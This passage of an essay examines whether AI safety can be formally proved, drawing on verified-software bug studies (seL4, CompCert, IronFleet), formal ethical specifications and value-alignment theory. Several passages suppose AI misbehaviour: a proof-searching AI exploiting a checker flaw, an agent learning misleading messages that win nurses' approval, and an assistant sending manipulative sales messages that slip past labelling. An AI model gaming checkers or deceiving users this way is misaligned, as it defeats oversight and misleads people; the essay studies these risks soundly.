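A toy version with *n* = 77 shows why. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by 77. The attacker picks 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23, and gets the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the user's program cannot determine which one the attacker picked. If it returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35 and finds the largest number that divides both 35 and 77. That number is 7, a factor of *n*, so the system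 is broken. If it returns 32, the same steps give the other factor, 11. If it returns 10 or 67, the attacker learns nothing and tries another number.

Rabin's theorem was still true, and the attack relies on the same fact as its proof, which is that square roots of this kind reveal the factors. The specification covered only attackers who could see encrypted messages but could not get any of their own decrypted. Daniel Bleichenbacher found a similar gap in 1998. He showed how to attack an early version of the RSA system by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts, which nobody had thought to include in a specification.

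Muehlhauser's example of a wrong proof is the security proof for a digital signature scheme called OMS, which Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof was only four pages long, but it contained an error that nobody had noticed. When mathematicians find an error in a proof, the theorem usually turns out to be true anyway, but this one was false.

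A proof checker would very likely have caught the error in OMS, because one of the steps did not follow. It would not have helped with Rabin, where the steps were valid. Muehlhauser thought that friendliness would be much harder to specify than security or safety, because it involves a lot of philosophy and people are bad at philosophy. He also did not expect anyone to verify a whole AI system, and suggested that engineers might verify only a top layer that controls the rest, which would limit the complexity the proof has to cover.

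He summarized MIRI's position as "If we prove it correct, it might work", together with the claim that without a proof it definitely won't. The argument supports only the first part, because it shows that a proof adds confidence, not that an unproved system must fail. Most of the software people rely on every day has no proof of correctness.

### How much doubt to leave over

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such doubts should do to an estimate of risk. Their subject was catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as the destruction of the Earth by a particle collider. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the experts' argument is sound. The experts' calculation gives the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The actual probability is

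P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) · P(not *A*)

Suppose a careful report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. A mistake could also mean that the risk is lower than the report estimated, but an estimate already close to zero can't fall much further.

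A proof that something cannot happen makes P(*X* | *A*) zero, leaving only the last term. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the specification or the proof is wrong, and a one in ten chance of catastrophe if so, the risk is one in a thousand despite the proof. For a superhuman agent, people will argue about the one in ten figure. Someone who thinks that almost any mistake in such an agent's goals would be fatal will put that probability close to 1, and will then need a far more reliable argument.

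Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers deserves retraction, based on how often journals retract papers and how that rate varies with the scrutiny the journals receive. They treated this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though an arithmetical error can kill. Ord and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that people who assess risks make one error per thousand simple calculations.

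They also split *A* into three conditions: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. This split shows how much machine-checking can achieve. A wrong specification counts here as a wrong model. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.99 and the model with probability 0.95. If a hand-written proof is correct with probability 0.95, the whole argument is sound with probability 0.89. If a machine-checked proof is correct with probability 0.9999, that rises to 0.94. A perfect checker would make almost no further difference, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the theory and the model.

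An error in a model can go unnoticed for years. The Java programming language's standard library contained a routine for searching sorted lists that failed on very large ones, and nobody noticed for nine years. The routine found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the result, but the sum of two large positions could exceed the largest number the program could store. A proof that used ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, would have missed the error.

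The paper recommends looking for a second, independent argument. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two proofs that an agent satisfies the same specification are not independent in this way, because an error in the specification affects both.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, treats the remaining doubt as decisive. He argues that we can at best hope for "Safer AI", never AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that this is not enough when human existence is at stake. He is right that the doubt never reaches zero, but the formula gives that result for every argument about the physical world, including arguments that it is safe to fly or to run a particle collider. Ord and colleagues use the more practical standard of whether the remaining risk is small enough relative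 to the stakes. A superhuman agent might well fail that test, but showing that it does requires an estimate of the risk, not just the observation that the risk is above zero.

### What happened when engineers verified real systems

By 2009 engineers had verified a usable system, the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, which controls memory and decides what other programs may use. The research group that developed seL4, Trustworthy Systems, describes it as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, of which they verified 7,500 lines of C. People wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand, and a program checked it. The project took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research and tool development.

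The theorem establishes that the C code never does anything that an abstract specification of what the kernel should do doesn't allow. It follows, for instance, that the kernel can't crash or get stuck in an endless loop, whatever the programs running on it try to do. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and left out 1,200 lines of code that start the machine. The team relied on ordinary testing for some operations on the processor's caches. Later they removed the assumption that the compiler was correct. According to the blog microkerneldude, automated tools now prove that the program the processor runs behaves as the C code does.

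The bugs they found are the best evidence here on Yampolskiy and Fox's claim. Heiser (2009), one of the kernel's developers, counted about 460: 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Testing had found 16. Many of the errors in the code were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, yet many would have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Complexity did produce errors, as the premise says, even in a program of under 10,000 lines by an expert team. But it did not make proof hopeless, because the attempt to prove the kernel correct exposed most of them.

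The team found the 150 errors in the specification largely because the specification disagreed with something else, such as the code or a property they were trying to prove. If the same mistake had been in both the specification and the code, the two would have agreed and the proof would have succeeded.

The effort needed to verify later changes shows how complexity affects a proof better than the number of lines does. When the team made a small local change, such as an optimisation, proving the kernel correct again took little work. But one new feature that changed less than 5 per cent of the code took about a person-year to verify, or 17 per cent of the original effort on the proof. It let the kernel create and delete a certain kind of permission while running, which broke invariants that much of the rest of the proof depended on. Verification took so much work because the change affected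 many other parts, much as the number of possible interactions between pairs of parts would suggest. Hibbard added several components of his design to repair the side effects of others, so a change to one would be likely to disturb the proofs about many of the rest.

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. The CompCert compiler has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the program's meaning. Outside researchers tested CompCert and other compilers by running randomly generated C programs through them and looking for cases where the results disagreed. They found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert, according to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017).

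Several of CompCert's errors were in its front end, which reads the source program and had not been proved correct at the time. One error made the compiler compare numbers as if none could be negative, so it treated −1 as a very large positive number, greater than 1. Another arose because the mathematical model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number that an instruction could hold. The assembler, a separate program, caught the faulty instructions. The testers found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, though they found some in those of all the other compilers. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert's latest version produce wrong code.

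Distributed systems are programs that keep data consistent across several computers even when messages get lost and machines fail. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months examining three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the rest of the machine | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost the data. |
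| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require that a request sent twice should take effect only once. |
| The verification tools | 3 | If IronFleet's theorem prover crashed, the tool that built the program reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. |

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year across four widely used systems without proofs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. But protocols are the hardest part for people to get right, so it is impressive that the proofs held there.

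Most of the faults were in a few hundred lines of code that handled ordinary tasks at the boundary of the verified program. Verdi's code, for example, was written as if one read from the network would always return a complete request. One fault did appear in code that came from the verified program. When a computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind and tried to catch up, Verdi crashed because it ran out of a certain kind of memory, and the proof did not cover memory use.

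Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record of the verified parts to a kind of redundancy. A verified part can violate its intended properties only if the code has a bug and the specification or the tools have a matching bug that hides it. If the chance of a bug in the code is 20 per cent and the chance of a matching bug is 1 per cent, both occur in 0.2 per cent of cases.

That multiplication again assumes the errors are independent, and this time a shared mistake makes things worse. Independence is a fair approximation for a protocol, because a slip in the code has little to do with how someone stated the goal. It is much less safe to assume for an ethical agent. If the designers misunderstand what it means to respect people, they will probably build that mistake into both the agent and the specification, and the proof will succeed despite it.

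### When AI writes the proofs

The seL4 proof was practical for one small program. Heiser estimated that repeating the verification would take 6 person-years, and claimed the method was feasible for up to about 10,000 lines of code. At the same rate, a million lines would take about 700 person-years, and probably more, given the extra work required when a new feature affected many others. If only people can write proofs, the amount of work is a serious obstacle to proving anything about a large system.

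In his 2005 message, Yudkowsky hoped an AI would do the work. He thought an AI could make provably correct changes to its own program if it was at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician. Such an AI was a distant prospect then. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of thinking by OpenAI's commercial ChatGPT Pro service. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that the collection includes solutions to hundreds of open questions.

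OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. It had warned that some results without a Lean version might have problems. AI-written proofs in ordinary mathematical prose seem to go wrong in the same way as human ones and to need the same checking by computer.

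Nobody had independently verified OpenAI's claims when Free Press Journal reported them. But a proof in Lean requires very little trust in whoever wrote it. Anyone can run the checker, and then needs to read only the definitions and the theorem statement to know what the proof establishes. This matters for AI safety, because people could accept a proof from a system whose honesty they doubted. They would need a very good checker, though, because a program that searches for anything the checker will accept might well find a fault like the one in IronFleet's build tool, which a human author would hardly ever stumble on.

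An AI's success in mathematics is only indirect evidence of how well it can verify software. A famous open problem has a statement that mathematicians already agree on, and its proof may depend on one new idea. The seL4 proof needed more than 150 invariants, many of them complicated and most of them connected, and establishing them took about 80 per cent of the team's effort in the larger of the proof's two stages. Still, this work seems well suited to an AI. Proposing a false invariant only wastes some computing time, because the checker will reject any attempt to prove it. A model that can settle open problems in number theory would probably be of some use here.

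Suppose AI cuts the work of writing proofs to a hundredth. Heiser put the verification of the kernel itself at 12 person-years, which would shrink to about six person-weeks. The specification took about four person-months, so it would become the largest part of the job. The team could still have specified the wrong thing. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) makes a related point about mathematical proofs, that checking whether one is valid and understanding the ideas behind it are separate steps.

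Fast automated proofs could nevertheless help people improve their specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a verified program, for instance by disabling a line, and then tries to verify it again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing something. On three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed averages of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts respectively to find the kind of gap they were looking for. Thousands of attempts are impractical if a person has to repair the proof each time, but a machine that could do it in minutes would make them routine.

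Even so, the tool only finds changes that the specification permits, and a person has to decide whether they matter. Fonseca and colleagues showed this by altering seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognised repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. They called this a bug in the specification, since someone who sends a request twice because of a bad connection generally expects it to take effect once. IronFleet's developers disagreed. They had known that the specification did not cover repeated requests, and thought that the property they set out to prove did not require it to. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear.

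## Stating ethics as a formal specification

IronFleet's developers and their critics could argue about repeated requests because both had an exact specification to read. A proof of ethical conduct needs an equally exact specification, and "treats people well" is too vague. Hibbard starts from the best-known attempt, the three laws that Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his 1942 story "Runaround". Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey people, and the third requires it to protect itself. Both apply unless they conflict with an earlier law.

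Hibbard imagines a robot police officer that sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. If the robot shoots, it injures the hitman. If it doesn't, its inaction allows the victim to come to harm. Either way, it breaks Asimov's first law, so if the environment model includes such a scene, the statement "this robot never breaks the first law" is false for every possible design. An engineer could still prove the statement by assuming that no such scene occurs, but then the theorem would apply only to a world where nobody has to be hurt to save someone else.

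Under Hibbard's softened law, "minimise the number of humans you kill or allow to be killed", the robot can always comply in principle, because some action always leads to the fewest such deaths. But it now has to predict the outcome of each action. For the hitman case, Hibbard gives probabilities and a value for each outcome, from 0 if both men die to 1 if neither is hurt. These values count the victim's survival four times as much as the hitman's.

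| | Robot shoots | Robot doesn't shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the hitman dies | 0.70 | 0 |
| Probability that the victim dies | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Expected number of deaths | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Expected value on Hibbard's scale | 0.764 | 0.36 |

The robot must shoot under Hibbard's values but hold its fire under the softened law, because shooting leads to slightly more deaths on average. Both are exact, and a proof that the robot obeys one would also prove that it disobeys the other.

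The softened law is also sensitive to small errors. If the robot estimates the victim's chance of dying at 0.80 instead of 0.70, it will shoot and break the rule it was trying to follow. A real agent can only approximate the minimum, so a proof would have to rule out errors of this size.

### Choosing the least bad plan

Optimising is easy, however, when there are only three options and someone has already listed what is wrong with each. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used this fact to design an agent for an unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The agent makes the high-level decisions, and conventional control software flies the aircraft. It is a BDI agent, a program with explicit beliefs (statements in its memory), desires (goals) and intentions (goals it is currently pursuing).

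In normal flight the agent uses plans that programmers wrote in advance, which the team assumed were ethical. If no plan applies, or the agent has tried one that failed, it asks a separate planner for new ones. The planner lists the ethical concerns that each new plan might violate, and the agent picks the most ethical plan. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) divides the work this way because engineers can test or verify routine decisions beforehand, but an emergency may require planning or learning methods that are much harder to verify.

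Each concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a graver violation. Given two plans, the agent prefers the one whose worst possible violation is less grave. If these are equally grave, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank, and if the numbers are also equal, it compares the plans at the next rank down. The team worked out three emergencies with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

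| Emergency | Plans, with the rank of each concern at risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway. | Turn left: own aircraft (1), runway lights (2). Turn right: own aircraft (1), people (3). Go straight on: manned aircraft (4). | Turn left |
| Another aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right, as the rules of the air require, has failed. | Turn left: turn-right rule (2). Land at once: low-flying rule (2), objects on the ground (3), other aircraft (4). Return to base: other aircraft (4). | Turn left; if that fails, return to base |
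| Fuel runs low. | Field with power lines: infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1). Field with people: people (5), low-flying rule (2). Empty road: infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2). | Empty road |

The team verified properties of the agent in the second emergency. A model checker explored every order in which the other aircraft could appear or vanish and each plan could work or fail. It checked four properties, one for each concern. The property for hitting objects on the ground, φ₃, was

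□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

Here □ means "always", B means "the agent believes", and φ₄ is the concern about hitting another aircraft. The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan might hit something on the ground, it also believes every other untried plan risks something at least as bad. The checker explored 54 states and took less than half a minute for each property.

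These four properties don't quite guarantee that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan. Suppose turning left has failed, so that the agent can only land immediately or return to base. Both plans risk a collision with another aircraft, but landing also violates two lesser concerns. An agent that chose to land would still satisfy all four properties, because returning to base also has a violation of rank 4. This case needs a further property, and Dennis and colleagues say that adding properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always makes the best choice.

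Their later journal article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), claims that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The agent can choose only from plans the planner generates, and its beliefs about what each plan would violate also come from the planner. In the original prototype, the team wrote a planner by hand for each emergency. The proof therefore covers the choice between plans and takes for granted most of the judgement a human pilot would need.

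*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that the model checker for agents of this kind examines the code the agent will actually run. This avoids a common weakness of proofs, which is that they cover only a separate model of the program. But the paper's example of a checkable property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, which does not guarantee that it has arrived.

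### When the rules themselves are wrong

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) distinguish between showing that a program follows its ethical rules and showing that they are the right rules. In one project, they and colleagues gave a robot Asimov's laws as a test code of ethics. The robot could intercept a person who was walking towards danger, and a governing program compared its possible tasks. The team used a model checker to examine every combination of comparisons between two or three tasks. It confirmed, for instance, that the program would choose a task that broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. The proof establishes that the program applies Asimov's laws correctly, but it does not fix the defects in the laws themselves.

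The designers had more trouble with a smart home. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits an action with both good and bad consequences only if the good outweighs the bad and the bad is not the means to the good. The designers gave the lights being on a value of −1, because electricity costs money, and the occupants' safety a value of 10. They expected the house to turn on the lights and start an evacuation if a fire broke out at night.

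The house's program applied the principle correctly when it ruled out the evacuation. The total value was acceptable, at 10 − 1 = 9, but people could leave only if they could see, and at night they could see only if the lights were on. Having the lights on had a negative value, so a bad consequence was the means to a good one, which the principle forbids.

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue, against some developers, that an ethical system needs further verification even if the people affected approve its values and priorities. Each line of the model looked sensible, and they think many people would have missed the consequence. The developers of the original system couldn't agree on how to repair it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that the cost would be a side effect and the evacuation could go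 ahead.

Their remedy is to check the rules against scenarios where people do agree on the right answer. For the house, they tried to verify that it always evacuates in a fire, day or night, whatever the other circumstances. For an aircraft making an emergency landing, they checked that it would use a public road only if no empty field was available. The checker tries every combination of circumstances in the model, but a person still has to think of the scenarios to check, such as a fire at night.

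### Priorities, hard rules and ties

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using ethical specifications in an AI's training as well as in its decisions. They build on model raising, a proposal that a language model learn values from the start of its training, along with everything else. Formal Raising adds explicit properties that a program can check, each with a priority. In their example, protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respect for autonomy 70, non-manipulation 60, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The numbers only rank the properties; they don't mean that protecting life is twice as important as truthfulness.

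For each possible action *a* and each priority level Π, the program counts the number *V*_Π(*a*) of properties at that level that the action violates. To compare two actions, it finds the highest level at which their counts differ and prefers the action with the lower count there.

Suppose an attacker asks an assistant where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger that person's life, so it violates protection of life but satisfies truthfulness. Giving a false location does the opposite. The violation counts differ at level 100, so the program selects the lie without comparing the counts at level 50. This exception follows from the order of the priorities, without a separate rule that allows lying to save a life. The program still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness.

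If the planner also proposes refusing to answer, and refusing endangers nobody, refusal violates neither property and ranks above the lie. Like the aircraft's agent, this program can only choose the best of the options it receives.

Designers can also make a property hard, which means the program rejects any action that violates it if some alternative violates no hard property. Drechsler and Plump make non-discrimination hard, and their example is an action that discriminates to avoid a minor inconvenience. But by their definition, a hard property outranks every ordinary one, including protection of life. The program would therefore endanger someone's life rather than discriminate, which few people would want in every case.

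If two actions have the same counts at every level, the program reports that the specification doesn't determine which to choose. A person can then decide, or the designers can add a property. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary choice would give a false impression of ethical certainty.

Nevertheless, the program can treat a doubtful choice as clear, because it records only whether each property is violated, not how badly. Suppose one action endangers a single person and involves a lie, while another endangers a thousand people and involves no lie. Each counts as one violation of protection of life, so the program compares them on truthfulness and chooses to endanger the thousand. The aircraft's ranking also ignores how badly a plan violates each concern. Drechsler and Plump say that more sophisticated versions could account for the amount of risk, but this would bring back the estimates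 that made Hibbard's softened law so fragile.

In the hitman case, the outcome depends on what counts as a violation. Shooting the hitman endangers his life and causes serious harm. If standing by while a man is murdered doesn't count as endangering life or causing harm, the program does nothing. If it counts as both, the two options tie, and the program asks a person what to do, even though the hitman is already taking aim.

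### Who assigns the labels

The program receives labels such as "endangers human life" or "violates autonomy", each true or false, and compares them. It does not examine the attacker, the victim or the words of a conversation. Drechsler and Plump state this limit. In their example, an assistant can either steer a user with misleading emotional pressure or set out the facts, make a recommendation and let the user decide. The program selects the second approach, provided that something outside the program has labelled the first as manipulative. If that label is wrong, the program's decision can be formally correct and ethically bad.

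A system that generates many options can turn occasional labelling errors into regular failures. Suppose an assistant is trying to sell something and drafts one honest message and a hundred manipulative ones. For each manipulative message, the labelling software has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing the manipulation. The chance that at least one of them gets a clean label is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. That message then ties with the honest one. Drechsler and Plump allow a system to break ties by some non-ethical objective, and if that objective is expected sales, the assistant will probably send the manipulative message, even though the proof about the comparison is correct.

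### Three possibilities

People might be able to specify safety in a way that a computer can check. They might be able to specify it, but not in a way that any computer can check in practice. Or they might not be able to specify it at all. These cases have different consequences for Hibbard's doubts about proof.

The bedside dispenser's dose limit and the aircraft's choice between labelled plans both belong to the first case. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) rejects the idea that alignment can be solved once and for all, but accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions.

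Chess is a simple example of the second case. "Never make a move that turns a won game into a lost one" is an exact rule about a finite game, but no computer can work out perfect play from the opening position. "Minimise the number of people killed" would be similar, even if people agreed on exactly which deaths to count. Großmann cites mathematical results that put many properties of general programs and neural networks in the same category. Engineers may still be able to prove something weaker, such as a bound on how far the agent falls short, and better automated provers may make some properties provable.

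In the third case, better provers don't help, because there is nothing to prove. The smart home's designers were briefly in this position when they knew they wanted the occupants to get out but couldn't agree on how the principle of double effect should apply to electricity.

Rewording a property can change how easy it is to check. "The agent never chooses an action labelled as a lie if there is an equally good alternative without that label" is easy to check. "The agent never lies" may not be, because someone has to define a lie and find a way to detect one. A developer's announcement that an AI has been proved honest could refer to either property, so it helps to check which one was proved.

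### Disagreement and moving targets

Großmann argues that alignment, the goal of making AI act in accordance with human intentions or values, isn't well defined, partly because the judgment of whether an AI was aligned can change over time. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. By the standards of the time, it would have done nothing wrong. If transformers later caused severe harm, anyone who judges alignment by outcomes would have to call that AI misaligned in retrospect, though nobody could have tested for this in advance. He concludes that people must fix the target beforehand, much as a court in a negligence case asks what someone could have known at the time. A verifier has to fix a specification anyway, so this requires no extra work.

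Deciding what the target should be is harder. People disagree about values, and no ranking of outcomes can satisfy some combinations of widely shared principles. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* describes several such theorems from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them uses four principles about populations, and the following illustrative numbers show how they conflict.

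- Start with a population in which everyone has a very good life, at welfare 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a large number of people whose lives are just worth living, at 1. Nobody has lost anything, so the result is no worse.
- Now let everyone have the same welfare, 2. If the added group was large enough, this greater equality makes the result at least as good.
- Raise everyone to 3. They are all better off, so this is better still.
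- The result is a huge population at welfare 3 that is better than the original one at 100. But by the remaining principle, some population with very good lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If we started with that population, we have a contradiction.

No utility function can satisfy all four principles, just as no robot can obey Asimov's first law in the hitman case. According to Eckersley, learning the values from people doesn't help if the system still learns a complete ranking.

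He suggests letting the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable rather than equal. If two outcomes are equal, a slight improvement to one makes it the better of the two, but incomparable outcomes may stay incomparable after such an improvement. He proves that at least two of the conflicting requirements must become uncertain in this way. Formal Raising currently has no such category. It reports a tie only when the violations match exactly, although Drechsler and Plump accept that their strict order of priorities may be too rigid.

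A specification with incomparable outcomes can still support a proof, for example that the agent never picks an outcome when a strictly better one is available, but it leaves more choices open. Eckersley lists what the agent might do in those cases, including doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a person, and admits that none is ideal.

Großmann adds that even an agreed target may be hard to infer from what people do, and that its implications can depend on facts nobody knows yet. For example, an AI might help a drug company improve a protein interaction, and a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction might appear afterwards. The target can also change as social norms change over the decades. AI systems may help to change those norms, which Großmann calls performative target shift. If people who talk to AI systems every day come to accept machines that make more decisions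 on their own, an AI that made too many decisions by the old standard may satisfy the new one.

This is the problem of altered raters on the scale of a whole society. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values should store what it learns as explicit rules, re-verify the rules against standard scenarios, and alert someone if they conflict. This could catch a household robot whose owner had gradually taught it to ignore a child. It wouldn't catch a change in what society regards as standard, since people would presumably update the scenarios as well.

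Großmann records two replies to his argument. Gabriel and Keeling accept that people have many different values, and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, though the new problem may be easier. People who disagree about a policy often accept the result of a vote on it. Part of the requirement is also easy to formalise. Drechsler and Plump write the rule that an agent needs permission as

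always (dangerous_action → authorized)

An engineer could try to prove that an agent satisfies this rule and that only the agreed procedure can set "authorized" to true, but the proof would not show that the procedure was fair.

In the other reply, Dai and Xiao argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives jointly without resolving the conflict. Großmann agrees that inconsistency doesn't prevent useful systems, but points out that somebody has to keep making ethical choices. Every time they revise the priorities, they also need a new proof.

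His arguments are strong against the hope of proving once and for all that an AI is aligned with human values, but weaker support for the claim that nothing here is well defined. Two hospitals that rank privacy differently can each write an exact specification, and an engineer can verify a system against either one. Disagreement about values makes it hard to choose between specifications, and changes in those values limit how long a choice remains good.

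### Testing "never deceives"

Perhaps a proof needn't cover contested values. People who disagree about how to rank populations may still agree that a machine shouldn't deceive its user, and a short list of such prohibitions might be enough. Prohibitions that forbid only actions also can't conflict with each other, because an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing. In the hitman case, the agent can't obey Asimov's first law because the law forbids inaction too.

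Suppose the bedside dispenser can send messages to a nurse. Drechsler and Plump describe truthfulness as avoiding "deliberate communication of believed falsehoods". For a BDI agent, which keeps its beliefs in a list, this can be stated precisely as a rule that the agent never sends a statement while its list contains the opposite. Dennis and colleagues checked properties that also referred to an agent's beliefs, so a similar model checker could probably verify this rule.

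Suppose the patient's allergy record is blank because nobody has filled it in, and the machine's memory includes that fact. When the nurse asks about allergies, the machine replies, "The record lists no allergies." The reply is true, so it satisfies the rule, but the nurse may well conclude that the patient has no allergies.

The designers could instead require that the machine never cause a false belief. This forbids the misleading reply, but it is too strict, because the machine would break the rule whenever a tired nurse misread a clear message. It also makes the specification depend on the nurse's beliefs, which the machine can only guess. And the rule loses the logical advantage of a prohibition, because the machine can break it by staying silent. If the machine normally warns about allergies, a nurse who gets no warning may assume there are none.

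A third version would forbid only attempts to mislead. Drechsler and Plump treat this as a separate property, non-manipulation, which they describe as not wilfully distorting another person's judgement. A checker could search a BDI agent's stored goals for any that involve someone else holding a false belief. But a program can learn to send whichever messages get the quickest approval from nurses. If misleading messages work best, it will send those, without storing any goal about what nurses believe.

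The word "never" is also a problem, because many people would want the assistant to lie to the attacker if a refusal would endanger the victim. With that exception, the rule depends on predicting danger to life, so it is no longer a narrow prohibition.

An engineer could therefore hope to prove the first version for an agent with explicit beliefs. The proof would be useful because it would rule out plain lies about anything in the agent's memory, but it would be misleading to call it a proof that the agent never deceives anyone.

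## The gap between a proof and the physical world

A rule about what an agent may tell a nurse refers to someone outside the program, so a proof can represent her only through a model. Hibbard argues that any such model will be an approximation, because an agent observes only part of its environment, has limited computing power for turning its observations into a model, and has to start from prior probabilities, which he calls arbitrary.

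The third and least obvious reason is that test results can't decide between hypotheses that fit them equally well. Suppose the bedside dispenser's pump has delivered 10,000 correct doses. One hypothesis is that the pump is always accurate. Another is that it is accurate 20,000 times and then delivers double. Both fit the record perfectly, so the choice between them depends entirely on their prior probabilities. If the prior halves with every extra bit of program length, and the first hypothesis takes ten fewer bits to write down, the odds are 2^10 = 1,024 to 1 in its favour. But program length depends on the programming language, and the second hypothesis would be shorter in a sufficiently odd language. Another 10,001 doses would distinguish these two hypotheses, but not two that first disagree about the millionth dose.

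Hibbard adds that the laws of physics aren't settled. We don't know the right mathematical framework for describing the state of the world, and advanced AI may never find it. Since an agent's internal states are also physical, he thinks we can't prove statements about them either.

This last point matters little for a hospital pump. The open questions in fundamental physics mostly concern extreme conditions, such as black holes and the early universe, and they aren't why pumps fail. Engineers can't use the laws that govern a rubber seal's particles to calculate how the seal will wear, so they rely on measurements and rules of thumb that work within certain limits. A complete theory of physics wouldn't change that.

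Hibbard's reasons all concern whether a model is true, so they don't count against conditional theorems. An engineer can still prove that if the pump behaves in a certain way, the patient receives a safe dose. The value of such a theorem depends on how good the evidence for its condition can be.

### The dispute of the 1980s

In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this incident. He argued that a correctness proof compares two descriptions, the program and the specification, and that both rest on the same model of the world. If that model omits the moon, the program can match its specification and still report a missile attack when the moon rises. Logicians have a good theory of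 how a description relates to a model, but none of how a model relates to the world, where the computer's actions take effect.

James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof could never guarantee how a program performs, even in theory. He distinguished an algorithm, an abstract object that people can reason about deductively, from a program running on a machine, which has physical causes and effects. He held that only observation can establish what a physical machine will do.

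The article provoked furious letters to the journal. Ten computer scientists, several of them prominent in verification, complained that Fetzer had attacked a claim their field did not make, since they knew that their proofs were about mathematical models of machines. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more conciliatory, and suggested that the public image of verification had come to differ from what its practitioners privately believed.

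The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Fetzer was right that a theorem about an algorithm isn't a theorem about a machine. But the calculations behind a bridge also describe a model rather than the physical structure, and they are still worth doing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is less reassuring for superhuman AI, because engineers learned which models to trust partly from bridge collapses.

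### Between the command and the patient

The dispenser's proof shows that the program never commands more than the recorded safe dose *L*. The patient is safe from an overdose only if several other things are also true.

| Assumption | One way it could fail |
|---|---|
| The processor runs the program as written. | Radiation flips a bit in its memory. |
| Nothing alters *L* while the program runs. | Another program overwrites it. |
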